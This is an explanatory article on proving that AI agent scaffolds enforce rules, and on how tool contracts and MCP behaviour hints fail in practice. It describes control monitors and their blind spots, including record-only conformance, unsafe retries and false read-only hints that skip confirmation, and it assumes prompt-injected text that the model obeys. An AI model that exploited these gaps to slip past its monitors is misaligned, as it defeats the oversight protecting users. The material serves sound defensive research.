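# When the tools and APIs that AI agents use do not behave as documented

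## What a proof about an agent assumes about its tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step, the model writes a request to another program (find this booking, refund that order, delete those files) and reads the answer before writing the next request. The programs that carry out these requests are the agent's tools. A tool can be a short function on the same computer or a remote service run by a payment company. A tool's API is the interface through which other programs call it.

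The model calls tools only through an ordinary program, the scaffold, which reads each request, passes it on or blocks it, sometimes repeats it, and returns the result to the model. Agents now do customer service and office work this way, where a wrong call can be hard to undo. Researchers have started to prove mathematically that a scaffold keeps its agent from breaking a given rule.

A proof about an agent needs a contract for each tool, describing what the tool does. The contract's precondition states what must be true before a call, and its postcondition states what is true afterwards. A full contract also has a frame condition, which states what the call leaves unchanged. Real tools often behave differently. They change things that their documentation doesn't mention, change their own behavior within a few months, or return an error for a request that succeeded. An agent can then break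 a rule even if the proof that it follows the rule is correct.

### Why the model can stay out of the proof

Nobody can prove what a large language model will write next, so these proofs assume nothing about it. The model affects the world only through requests that the scaffold reads and may refuse, so the prover shows that the scaffold follows the rule for every possible model output. Engineers can similarly prove that a lift's doors stay shut between floors for every possible sequence of button presses, without a theory of why people press the buttons.

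*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) leaves the model's weights and training out of scope and treats the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle", meaning a source of requests that an attacker might be choosing. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) treat the model in a scaffold they built at Amazon the same way. They assume that an attacker controls some of the text the model reads, such as a web page or a letter, and that the model follows any instructions in that text. They conclude that the model can then reach only what its permissions cover, which may still be enough to do damage.

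The proof is usually by induction on the number of steps, as in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026). The rule holds at the start. Suppose it holds after $k$ steps, and the model, assumed to be hostile, makes one more request. If the scaffold blocks the request, nothing changes. If the scaffold allows it, its check has established that the rule will still hold after the call. The proof does not depend on how the model arrived at the request.

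Proofs that allow the model to output anything must also allow it to output nothing. They can therefore show that certain things never happen, such as a refund above the limit or a second charge, but not that the agent ever finishes its task.

The tools come in at the words "after the call". Whether the rule still holds then depends on what the call does, and for that the prover has only the contract. Write $T \models C$ for "tool $T$ meets contract $C$". For a scaffold $S$, tools $T_1, \dots, T_k$ and a rule $R$, the theorem has this form:

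$$(T_1 \models C_1) \wedge \dots \wedge (T_k \models C_k) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{for every model } M, \text{ every run of } S \text{ with } M \text{ satisfies } R$$

The theorem covers every possible model, so it assumes nothing about the model that could turn out to be false. It does assume that each tool meets its contract. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but it can't confirm the assumption itself, because it has no access to the payment company's servers. If one tool breaks its contract, the theorem is still true, since an implication with a false hypothesis holds whatever its conclusion, but it no longer guarantees anything about the agent. Bugs have entered formally verified systems through false assumptions of this kind.

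Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. When a theorem needs a named assumption about the outside world, the theorem's statement includes it, and the assumption's definition comes with the observations that would refute it. Their theorem about undoing edits, for instance, guarantees that the runtime can restore a file to its earlier bytes if the storage of the version-control system Git returns the bytes it hashed. For calls that leave the machine, they do not claim that L3M makes outside services act exactly once. If the scaffold crashes after a tool has acted but before the result is recorded, somebody has to reconcile the record with what the tool did or retry in a way that does no harm.

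### Documentation, contract and implementation

A tool's documentation, its formal contract, and its implementation are easy to confuse. The proof uses only the contract, which somebody wrote from the documentation, often without being able to see anything else. The implementation is the code that runs, and only it moves the money.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which servers describe tools to agents and run them. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a prose description and an input schema, and may also contain an output schema and annotations about behaviour. A schema specifies the structure of the data. The output schema for a sample weather tool requires the temperature to be a number, so a server that returned 22.5 degrees for every city on every day would conform to it.

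The annotations come closer to a contract. A server can mark a tool as read-only, for example, or as idempotent, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. But these marks are hints, and clients must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. One question they want people to ask of any new annotation is "Is it a hint or a contract?" If its value depends on its being true, they recommend using the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead.

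Writing a contract from prose also means filling gaps. Suppose a payment tool's documentation reads "Charges an invoice and returns the charge ID". The contract must specify what happens if the invoice already has a charge, whether an error means that no money moved, and whether the call can touch other invoices, but the documentation covers none of these. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found such gaps when they wrote contracts for the simulated tools of four agent benchmarks. They made each clause cite the text that supported it and flagged the clauses that had no support. For a tool that sells extra mobile data, they flagged both frame clauses, which state what a call leaves unchanged, because they had to decide for themselves what a data purchase should leave alone.

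When may a prover rely on a contract, then? The test is inclusion. Every behaviour of the implementation must be among the behaviours that the contract allows, where a behaviour is a call together with its answer and all the changes it makes. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the general form. A contract has a set $A$ of behaviours that it assumes of a component's surroundings and a set $G$ that it guarantees in return, and a component $M$ is a valid implementation if

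$$[\![M]\!] \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

that is, if everything $M$ can do either satisfies the guarantee or happens where the assumption has already failed. For a tool, $A$ is the precondition, and $G$ is the postcondition together with the frame condition. Outside its precondition the tool may do as it likes.

A tool's contract must allow everything the real tool does, but allowing extra behaviour only makes the proof harder. Suppose a contract lets a tool that lists charges omit any charge less than a minute old, while the real tool never omits one. The prover may have to add a one-minute wait to the scaffold before the proof goes through, but the result is sound. Now suppose the real tool lags by a minute and the contract doesn't mention it. The proof is easy and the checker accepts it, but its conclusion about the running system is false, and the agent charges a customer twice.

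Xiao and colleagues apply the definition to the agent, so their system, ContrAgent, treats the tools as part of the agent's surroundings. In one of their examples, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the agent guarantees that refunds stay within the authorized limit. If the service fails, the contract counts as satisfied no matter what the agent refunds, which is another case of the useless truth described above. ContrAgent therefore gives separate verdicts for a failed assumption and a broken guarantee, and blocks the run if either occurs. It can detect a tool's failure only if the failure shows in the calls, the answers or the session's records.

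### Soteria: a proof and a run-time check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines nearly all of these pieces in one working system. It has the model write a plan before acting, tries to prove that the plan complies with the company's policy, and then monitors its execution.

The first step is to write a contract for each tool, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. A language model drafts the contracts, along with logical formulas for the policy, from the policy document and each tool's input and output types and docstring (the programmer's comment describing the function). People then inspect the drafts, check clause by clause that every enforceable policy rule about changing data has a formula, and add any that are missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 policy formulas. Even so, He and colleagues later found more mistakes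 and omissions in the policy formulas while auditing their results. Because the reviewers compare the drafts only with written documents, they can spot a contract that misreads a tool's documentation but not documentation that misdescribes the tool.

Given a task, the model writes its plan as a small program of states and transitions. In the paper's running example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the booking with a tool named Get-Resv, computes its age with Hours-Diff, and calls Cancel-Resv if the booking is at most 24 hours old, but otherwise refuses. For each state $s$ in the plan, Soteria keeps a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have at that point. Where the plan calls tool $a$ with arguments $\vec{v}$ and stores the answer in $r$, Soteria adds the postcondition $Q_a(\vec{v}, r)$ to the formula. From then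 on, the verifier treats the postcondition as a fact, although no tool has run yet.

The formulas give rise to proof obligations. Before each call to $a$ under a branch condition $g$, the known facts must imply the tool's precondition $P_a$:

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(\vec{v})$$

Other obligations require that at least one branch be open at every state, so that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every complete path through the plan satisfy the policy. To check the policy, Soteria keeps a log, which exists only inside the proof, of each call's position, arguments and answer. The cancellation plan fails the policy obligation. The policy requires a call to No-Flown, which confirms that none of the flights has taken place, before any cancellation. No path through the plan contains that call, so the No-Flown log is empty where the obligation requires an entry, and Soteria sends the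 plan back to the model for repair.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, does the proving. Its annotations include preconditions, postconditions and frame conditions (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). For a program $s$ with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, Dafny computes the weakest precondition $wp(s,Q)$, which is exactly what must be true beforehand for $s$ to finish with $Q$ true. An automatic solver then looks for a case in which $P$ holds and $wp(s,Q)$ does not. If the solver shows that no such case exists, the program passes (*MINIF2F-DAFNY*, 2025). In Soteria, the facts assumed in these checks include the tools' postconditions, so a pass is only as reliable as the tools' contracts. He and colleagues explicitly assume that the actual tool satisfies its postcondition whenever its precondition holds.

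They do not leave it at that. At run time a monitor tests each proposed call against the tool's precondition and the policy formulas, and blocks the call if it would break either. When the answer comes back, the monitor tests the answer against the postcondition. A failure at this point ends the run, because the contracts are then unsound and nobody can trust what Dafny proved from them. (*ToolGate* (2026) describes a similar check that discards the failing result.)

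This check is sensible but narrow, because Soteria's postconditions are formulas over only the inputs and outputs of a call. The run stops if Cancel-Resv returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", but the check passes if the call returns "cancelled" and has also deleted the passenger's other bookings. Soteria also doesn't count a network timeout as a broken contract. In its strict mode, the error goes back to the model, which retries from the same point in the plan. Retrying is harmless only if the timed-out call did nothing or a second call has no further effect.

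He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many tools. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With every model, every task ended without a violation (100% conformance). The same models reached at most 93% with no guardrail or with one of three existing guardrail systems. The agents also completed more tasks with Soteria. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. On Toolathlon, all success rates were low, at 9 to 19% with Soteria and at most 12% without it.

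The monitor accounts for most of the rise to a perfect score. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, conformance was 74% with unverified plans, 80% with verified ones, and 100% with the monitor running. That result is nearly inevitable because the monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that the score counts. But blocking cannot enforce duties to act later, such as reading a file back after writing it, and the plans are useful for those.

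Conformance also depends on the record of a run rather than the actual state of the world. Formally, a run conforms if the recorded sequence of calls, arguments and responses satisfies every policy formula and each call met its precondition. The definition omits postconditions, and the database state affects only the separate measure of whether the agent finished the task. If No-Flown had wrongly returned "true" for a passenger already in the air, the cancellation that followed would have counted as conforming.

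He and colleagues do not report how many runs stopped on a failed postcondition, so their results do not show whether any of the tested tools broke its contract. The audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues gives part of the answer, because it covers the state-changing tools of τ²-bench. They confirmed no defect in the retail domain and one in the airline domain, where the tool that cancels a reservation never releases the seats. A log line in the tool's code records this. Whether the defect breaks a contract depends on who wrote the contract. The auditors took their clause about seats from the log line, which no agent ever sees, and not from the docstring. A contract that a model drafted from the docstring, as in Soteria, would most likely contain no clause about seats for the tool to break.

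None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so it probably did not affect the Soteria scores. No tool is known to have broken a contract in the Soteria experiments, but this is only weak reassurance because the audit was incomplete. Of its 180 clause checks on τ²-bench, 96 were untestable because no probe reached the state in question, and Toolathlon was not among the four benchmarks it covered. The experiments also ran everything except the language models on one machine, against simulated services and local servers, where tools are about as likely to keep their contracts as they are anywhere.

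### One charge per invoice

A smaller example shows where a proof uses its assumptions. An agent must pay a set of invoices through a payment service, charging each invoice once. No invoice may ever have more than one charge, and any invoice the agent reports as paid must have a charge.

Let $n(i)$ be the number of charges for invoice $i$ that exist at the payment service. The service offers two tools, with these contracts:

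```
charge(i)
  requires  i is an existing invoice
  ensures   on success, n(i) goes up by one
            on error, n(i) stays as it was
            n(j) stays as it was for every other invoice j

list_charges(i)
  requires  i is an existing invoice
  ensures   the answer lists all n(i) charges for i, or is an error
            no charge appears or disappears
```

The scaffold is short:

```
when the model asks to charge i:
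    if i is not an existing invoice, refuse
    call list_charges(i)
    unless the answer is an empty list, refuse
    send charge(i)
    while no answer comes, send the same request again

when the model asks to report i as paid:
    refuse, unless the record holds a success answer to charge(i)
    or a non-empty list from list_charges(i)
```

Three facts about the setting belong to the proof as well. The scaffold handles one request from the model at a time, no other program charges these invoices, and the agent has no tool for refunds. The remaining hypotheses concern the tools, and there are five of them:

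- *Effects*: a call changes only what its contract lists.
- *Stability*: the tool still behaves as it did when the prover made the proof.
- *Answers*: the response is a true account of what happened.
- *Repetition*: sending a call again adds nothing.
- *Visibility*: a read shows every earlier write.

Contracts seldom state all five assumptions. The contracts above spell out effects and answers, but they imply visibility only through the word "all". They don't mention repetition, though the scaffold depends on it. Stability over months does not fit naturally in a contract, because a contract describes a single call.

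The first rule is that $n(i) \le 1$ for every invoice at all times. We prove this by induction on the number of requests the scaffold has handled. At the start no invoice has a charge, so the rule holds. Suppose the rule has held so far and the model makes another request of any kind.

If the model outputs a request for something other than a charge, the scaffold may call another tool, such as one that emails a receipt. By *effects*, that call creates no charge, so the rule still holds. If the model outputs a request for a charge and the scaffold rejects it, the scaffold has made at most one call to `list_charges`, which by *effects* changes nothing.

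In the remaining case, `list_charges(i)` returns an empty list and the scaffold goes ahead with the charge. By *answers*, the empty list means that the service looked and found nothing, not that the lookup failed. By *visibility*, the service checked every charge that anyone had made up to then. Together these give $n(i) = 0$. No other program can add a charge before the scaffold sends its own. By *effects*, `charge(i)` adds at most one charge to invoice $i$ and none to any other invoice. Even if the scaffold sends several copies of the request, by *repetition* they add at most one charge in total, and a copy that arrives after the answer adds nothing. So $n(i) \le 1$, and the induction holds. Every step also assumes *stability*, because the prover wrote the contracts before the scaffold made these calls.

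For the second rule, suppose that the scaffold lets through a report that invoice $i$ is paid. The record then contains either a success response to `charge(i)` or a list that includes a charge for $i$. By *answers*, that charge existed when the response came. By *effects*, no later call removed it as a side effect, and the agent has no refund tool, so the charge still exists when the report goes out. Both steps again rely on *stability*.

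The second proof needs neither *repetition* nor *visibility*. A list that misses a recent charge can make the scaffold withhold a true report, but it cannot produce a false one. Neither proof uses the clause that an error leaves $n(i)$ unchanged, so the prover can weaken that clause to allow a charge. The theorem then also covers a payment service that takes the money and returns an error. On the next request for the same invoice, `list_charges` shows the charge and the scaffold refuses.

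## What false assumptions have done to verified systems

The theorem about invoices guarantees nothing once a tool breaks its contract. If `list_charges` omits a charge, the agent may still charge each invoice only once for years, or it may soon charge one twice.

Read literally, one bad answer about one invoice cancels the guarantee for every invoice and every run, even for runs that ended before the fault. The proof supports more than that. The induction handles one request at a time and relies only on calls already made, so it also gives a statement about single runs. For a run $r$ and any number $m$,

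$$(\text{the first } m \text{ calls of } r \text{ meet their contracts}) \;\Rightarrow\; (r \text{ satisfies } R \text{ up to call } m).$$

The rule therefore holds at least until the first call that breaks a contract. After that, it may still hold for other invoices, because the argument for invoice 8 depends only on the calls about invoice 8 and the assumption that no other call affects it. Invoice 8 is as safe as before if `list_charges` omits a charge for invoice 7, but not if a charge meant for invoice 7 is applied to invoice 8.

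Assumptions that contradict each other do more damage. Suppose somebody adds a refund tool and copies the frame condition from `list_charges`. The new contract guarantees that a successful `refund(i)` lowers $n(i)$ by one, and also that no charge appears or disappears. Together these give $n(i) - 1 = n(i)$, hence $0 = 1$, from which anything follows. The prover can now show both that the invoice has no charges after a refund and that it has seven. It can prove every obligation that comes after a successful refund, and the checker accepts the proofs.

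A false assumption about the compiler for Lean, a proof checker, allowed an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The security firm used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. Lean's core checker was not at fault, because the proof relied on the compiler as an extra assumption, which Lean's `#print axioms` command lists by name.

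One defence is to try to prove an obviously false statement after each call and treat success as a warning sign. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) applied a related check, vacuity detection, to software that others had already verified. Vacuity detection looks for postconditions that no execution can reach, which a verifier passes without testing anything. The check exposed real errors in the specifications, and bugs of this kind had survived for years.

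### Which conclusions survive

Deleting one assumption and running the checker again shows which proofs depend on it. A conclusion may still hold when its proof breaks, since there may be another way to prove it. Showing that the conclusion is false requires finding a run in which it fails. The table does this for the two rules of the invoice example, dropping one assumption at a time and keeping the others.

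| Assumption dropped | No invoice has two charges | A payment reported as made exists |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Fails if the tool that emails receipts also charges the invoice | Fails if a later call to some other tool voids the charge |
| Answers | Fails if a failed lookup comes back as an empty list | Fails if `charge` returns success without charging |
| Repetition | Fails if two copies of one request each make a charge | Survives |
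| Visibility | Fails if the list omits a charge made a second earlier | Survives |

When *stability* is lost, which of these results follows depends on the behaviour that changed. A company that learns its payment service duplicates retried requests should look for double charges, but it can still trust the agent's reports that an invoice is paid. Statements about the scaffold alone still hold in every row. For example, whatever the tools do, the scaffold never starts a charge unless it has just received an empty list for that invoice.

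*Effects* is the hardest assumption to meet, because the proof depends on it holding for every tool the agent has. The email tool's contract must be correct even though the agent doesn't use that tool to pay invoices.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on which assumptions fail in practice comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers. IronFleet implements Multi-Paxos and Verdi implements Raft, both protocols by which servers agree on a single order of operations so that they look like one machine to clients. Chapar aims for a weaker property called causal consistency, which means that a client that sees an effect also sees its cause.

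In all three systems, the verified code reaches the network and the disk through a thin layer of unverified code called the shim, much as an agent acts through its tools. The proof assumes that the shim and the operating system beneath it behave in certain ways.

The team read the code, specifications and documentation, listed the assumptions they found and tried to break them. They built a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs and conditions, to disturb the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They did not examine the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers.

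They found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layers, 2 in specifications and 3 in the tools around the verifier. Nine of the shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi had eight shim bugs and Chapar had three. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

One Chapar bug occurred when the network delivered a message twice, a failure of *repetition* in the terms of the invoice example. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network. In the team's test, client A sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first update again. The server checks only that all causally earlier updates have arrived. They have, so it applies "NA" again and overwrites "Request". Client C then reads the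 reply but finds no request.

Verdi's servers mishandled an error when restarting after a crash. They logged each operation and, after every 1,000 events, saved a snapshot of their state and cleared the log. A restarting server tried to open the snapshot and, if that failed, proceeded as if no snapshot existed. But opening a file can also fail for a temporary reason, such as too many open files. The server then ignored its snapshot and could answer clients as if it had processed no operations before the crash. An invoice scaffold that treats a failed lookup as an empty list makes the same mistake.

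The third case is the closest to a badly documented tool. Chapar used a function from OCaml's standard library to send messages between servers. If a message was too big for a UDP packet, the function returned an error but kept the beginning of the message in an internal buffer, then sent that fragment in front of the next message. The team built a case in which the two combined into a well-formed packet with contents no client had ever sent, and the receiving servers stored it. The library's documentation did not mention this behavior, and OCaml's developers confirmed the problem.

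Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the communication properties stated in their semantics hold. They were right, and the theorem was still valid, but it didn't apply to servers that communicate over UDP.

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. Clients resend a request when they get no reply, so the server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's code did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the duplicate check off, the program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one increment could leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't accept that it was a bug. They had known about it, their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution, and an application could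 filter duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code. If a later change had broken the duplicate check, the library could still have passed verification, and a payment service built on it could have charged customers twice.

Two of the tool bugs combined to make IronFleet's build program declare any program verified, including one that asserted "false". The IronFleet distribution shipped its automatic prover with incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build program read the first line of output, which reported no errors, and stopped before the line about the crash.

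Over more than eight months, including a deliberate search for protocol bugs, the team found none in the verified protocols themselves. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 reports, 12 concerned protocol errors, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, since those systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, distributed protocols are easy to get wrong, and the proofs seem to have prevented errors here. A verified component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching one that hides it. The shim had no such protection, so a single mistake there was enough to cause a failure.

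Proof removed the errors it covered, and the remaining errors were in its assumptions. The bugs were in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on, so Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing that edge separately. They linked small test programs directly to Verdi's shim, without the verified code, to check that messages arrived intact and that the log survived recovery. Their fuzzer sat between the program and the operating system and produced behaviour that the operating system permits but rarely shows, such as duplicated packets, half-finished disk writes and spurious errors. To test specifications, they suggest deliberately breaking the implementation and checking that verification then fails. Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so this figure doesn't predict how well it would work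 on a fourth system.

### Later evidence

Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, but later work has mostly found the same pattern. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), most bugs found in its releases were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions and is assumed to be correct without proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million fuzzing runs on a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, and a crash in the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

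Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains some of them. To round a division by $N$ to the nearest whole number, one adds $N/2$ before dividing. A libcrux specification for a function that divides by a power of two added 1664, which is the right constant for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. The running code used the correct constant, so the proof that it matched the specification should have failed, but the build settings made the verifier accept that module's proofs without checking them.

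Bhargavan (2026), a libcrux developer, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL*, an older library from the same line of work, had errors in its specifications twice in nine years of use, and more often in small unverified pieces of platform code. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The rounding error refutes this only if a module counts as verified when nobody has run its proof. I don't think it does, but the project's own status file listed the module as verified, and users had little reason to doubt the file.

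A specification can also be too weak to catch the error. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI coding agents wrote security software and proved it, and the prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The proofs for that module covered only run-time errors such as overflow, so they passed. The first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, failed.

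The JavaScript engine described in *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) is the most useful of the later cases for anyone writing tool contracts. The engine writes machine code while it runs and must then ask the operating system to flush the processor's instruction cache, or the processor may execute stale instructions. The engine did not check whether that request succeeded. The proof still passed because the formal model had no instruction cache. The model and the code shared the same optimistic assumption, so checking one against the other could not reveal the error. An AI agent built on a different language model was asked to look for unrealistic assumptions, and within minutes it found this one and another about memory addresses. After the formal model was corrected, the old proofs failed, and the failures showed which code had to change. Ebner's contract for system calls now allows for the failure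 of any call.

### From servers to agents

Most of the failures in Verdi and Chapar came from behaviour that the operating system and the network are allowed to show, and that the programmers could have looked up. The OCaml buffer was the exception. With an agent's tools, behaviour that can't be looked up may well be the norm, since a remote service's documentation can omit it.

An agent with many tools also depends on more assumptions than a verified kernel does. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind a verified operating-system kernel on one page. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, and people have reviewed the low-level parts by hand. Even so, the maintainers expect the assumptions to cause trouble sooner than the proof. An agent with 50 tools needs 50 contracts. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong,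 the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 39%. The 1% is only an illustration, and nothing in these studies supports a figure that low.

*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an agent's situation, because it verifies programs that call other services in order to manage clusters of servers. The proof assumes that a handwritten model of one service's API, ZooKeeper's, is correct, and that a running cluster eventually answers every request. Readers can check the model against ZooKeeper's code, which is open source, but a payment company's customers usually can't see the code behind its API.

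Fonseca and colleagues could also put their fuzzer underneath the shim and run everything on their own machines. An agent's developer can do only the first of these. A test program placed between the scaffold and a tool can duplicate requests, delay answers and return false errors, which shows whether the scaffold handles them. The test doesn't show whether the real service ever behaves that way, or does something worse that nobody thought to simulate.

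## Tools that do more, less or other than they say

The *effects* assumption is that a call changes only what its contract lists. A tool can break this assumption and still return the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, give the example of a tool that is described only as looking up a user's profile in a database. The code returns the profile, but it also writes the current time to the user's record as the time of last access. A scaffold that checks only the answer would not detect this change.

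### What a call leaves alone

A frame condition rules out extra changes of this kind. Picture the state of the world as a long list of locations, each with a value: a customer's address, an account balance, the slot where a charge for invoice 7 would go. Let $s(\ell)$ be the value at location $\ell$ before a call and $s'(\ell)$ the value after it. If $W$ is the set of locations that the contract lets the call change, the frame condition is

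$$s'(\ell) = s(\ell) \quad \text{for every } \ell \notin W.$$

An empty slot counts as a location, so creating a charge also counts as a change. In Dafny, the language that Soteria uses for its proofs, a programmer lists $W$ in a `modifies` clause, and the verifier rejects a method that writes to any other existing object. Dafny can check this because it has the method's code. For a remote tool, the prover can use the same clause but has to assume that it holds.

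A proof rarely needs the whole condition. Proving the first rule in the invoice example only requires that the tools other than `charge` leave the number of charges unchanged, so a tool that also records the time of last access would do no harm. Recording that time would matter to an agent that has to close accounts nobody has used for a year, because looking up an account to check would make it count as used.

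Ordinary documentation seldom states a frame condition, which says what a tool leaves unchanged. A page that reads "Emails a receipt to the customer" won't list every invoice, password and other company record that sending a receipt doesn't affect. Writers list what changes, and readers assume that nothing else does. That assumption is right only if the list is complete. The writer often can't complete it, because other teams later add logging, notifications and automatic database updates, and some effects depend on how each customer has configured the service.

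Even an accurate description can leave $W$ open. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which looks at which files MCP servers can reach, points out that a description can state that a tool stages local files but not specify which directories it may use. A prover who needs to know that the tool won't overwrite the scaffold's own log can't find that out from such a description.

Most MCP tool descriptions lack detail. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools. All had the required name, description and input schema, but only 234 had an output schema, and only 7% of the descriptions gave any security guidance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, checked 10,831 servers for 18 kinds of flaw. They found 3,093 servers that did not describe return values and 3,449 that gave a parameter the wrong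 meaning. The second flaw is worse for a contract written from the description. If the description gives a refund amount in dollars but the code treats it as cents, the contract will be wrong about every refund.

Tiwari (2026), in *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, reports second-hand on a smaller study of 856 tools, which found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. That figure mostly measures writing quality, since a description can be vague or incomplete without being false. Rewriting the descriptions raised the agents' task success by a median of only 5.85 percentage points.

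Tool developers have a reason to write fuller descriptions. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a language model chose among servers with equivalent functions, and 72% of its selections went to the server whose description met the researchers' quality standard, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But the model can't see the code when it chooses, so a fuller description should make it more likely to pick a server whether or not the description is true.

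### Four hints about behaviour

The Model Context Protocol defines four optional true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour. When a hint is omitted, its default value is the worst case, whereas human readers who see no mention of other changes assume there are none. The meanings and defaults below come from the protocol's schema.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
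| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (when false, it only adds things) | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The second and third hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. By default, a tool with no hints therefore counts as one that may change or destroy anything. No tool can violate this default as a contract, because it allows every behaviour, but that also makes it nearly useless.

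Two of the hints amount to crude frame conditions. A read-only tool has an empty $W$. A non-destructive tool may create things but leaves existing things as they were. Neither is precise enough for the invoice example, where the proof requires that the tool that emails receipts never creates a charge. The tool sends email, so its author can't truthfully mark it read-only. Marking it non-destructive wouldn't rule out a second charge, because that would be an addition. No combination of the four hints would make this proof possible, even if every server's author told the truth.

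A server's author can also set a hint falsely. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling all the annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

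A false `readOnlyHint` is the most serious case, because clients mainly use the hint to skip a confirmation dialog, which is the one step where a person might have stopped the damage.

Most clients seem to ignore at least one of the hints. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts. A host is the application, or the toolkit for building one, that runs the model and forwards its calls, so it acts as the scaffold. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to an ordinary call. Some hosts prompted the user about every call anyway, and most of the others prompted the user about none.

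They then estimated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool would still run without approval because it carries one of those marks. The share rises to at least 10.6% when they include destructive tools that their automatic search missed. A read-only mark on a destructive tool is a false frame condition, and the protocol has no mechanism for catching it.

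Many tools carry no hints at all, though the share depends on the sample. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the tool lists of 4,838 remote servers from the official registry in July 2026. Of the 98,291 tools listed, 26.0% had no hints. But one publisher contributed 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each; excluding that publisher, the share without hints was 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 1,626 of the 2,766 tools (58.8%) in a random draw from the registry. Developers in that sample tended to add hints to all of a server's tools or to none, with 72 servers having hints on every tool and 122 having none.

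Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1% of the tools in their census declare a destructive operation. They did not call the tools or read their code, so the census doesn't show how many of the other 96.9% can destroy something.

Five proposals for new annotations, such as `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`, were open in March 2026. An interest group of the Model Context Protocol is also considering whether servers should be able to annotate individual responses. These annotations could list what a particular call had changed, which would be far more useful to a prover than a general warning, although the list would still be the server's own account of what it did.

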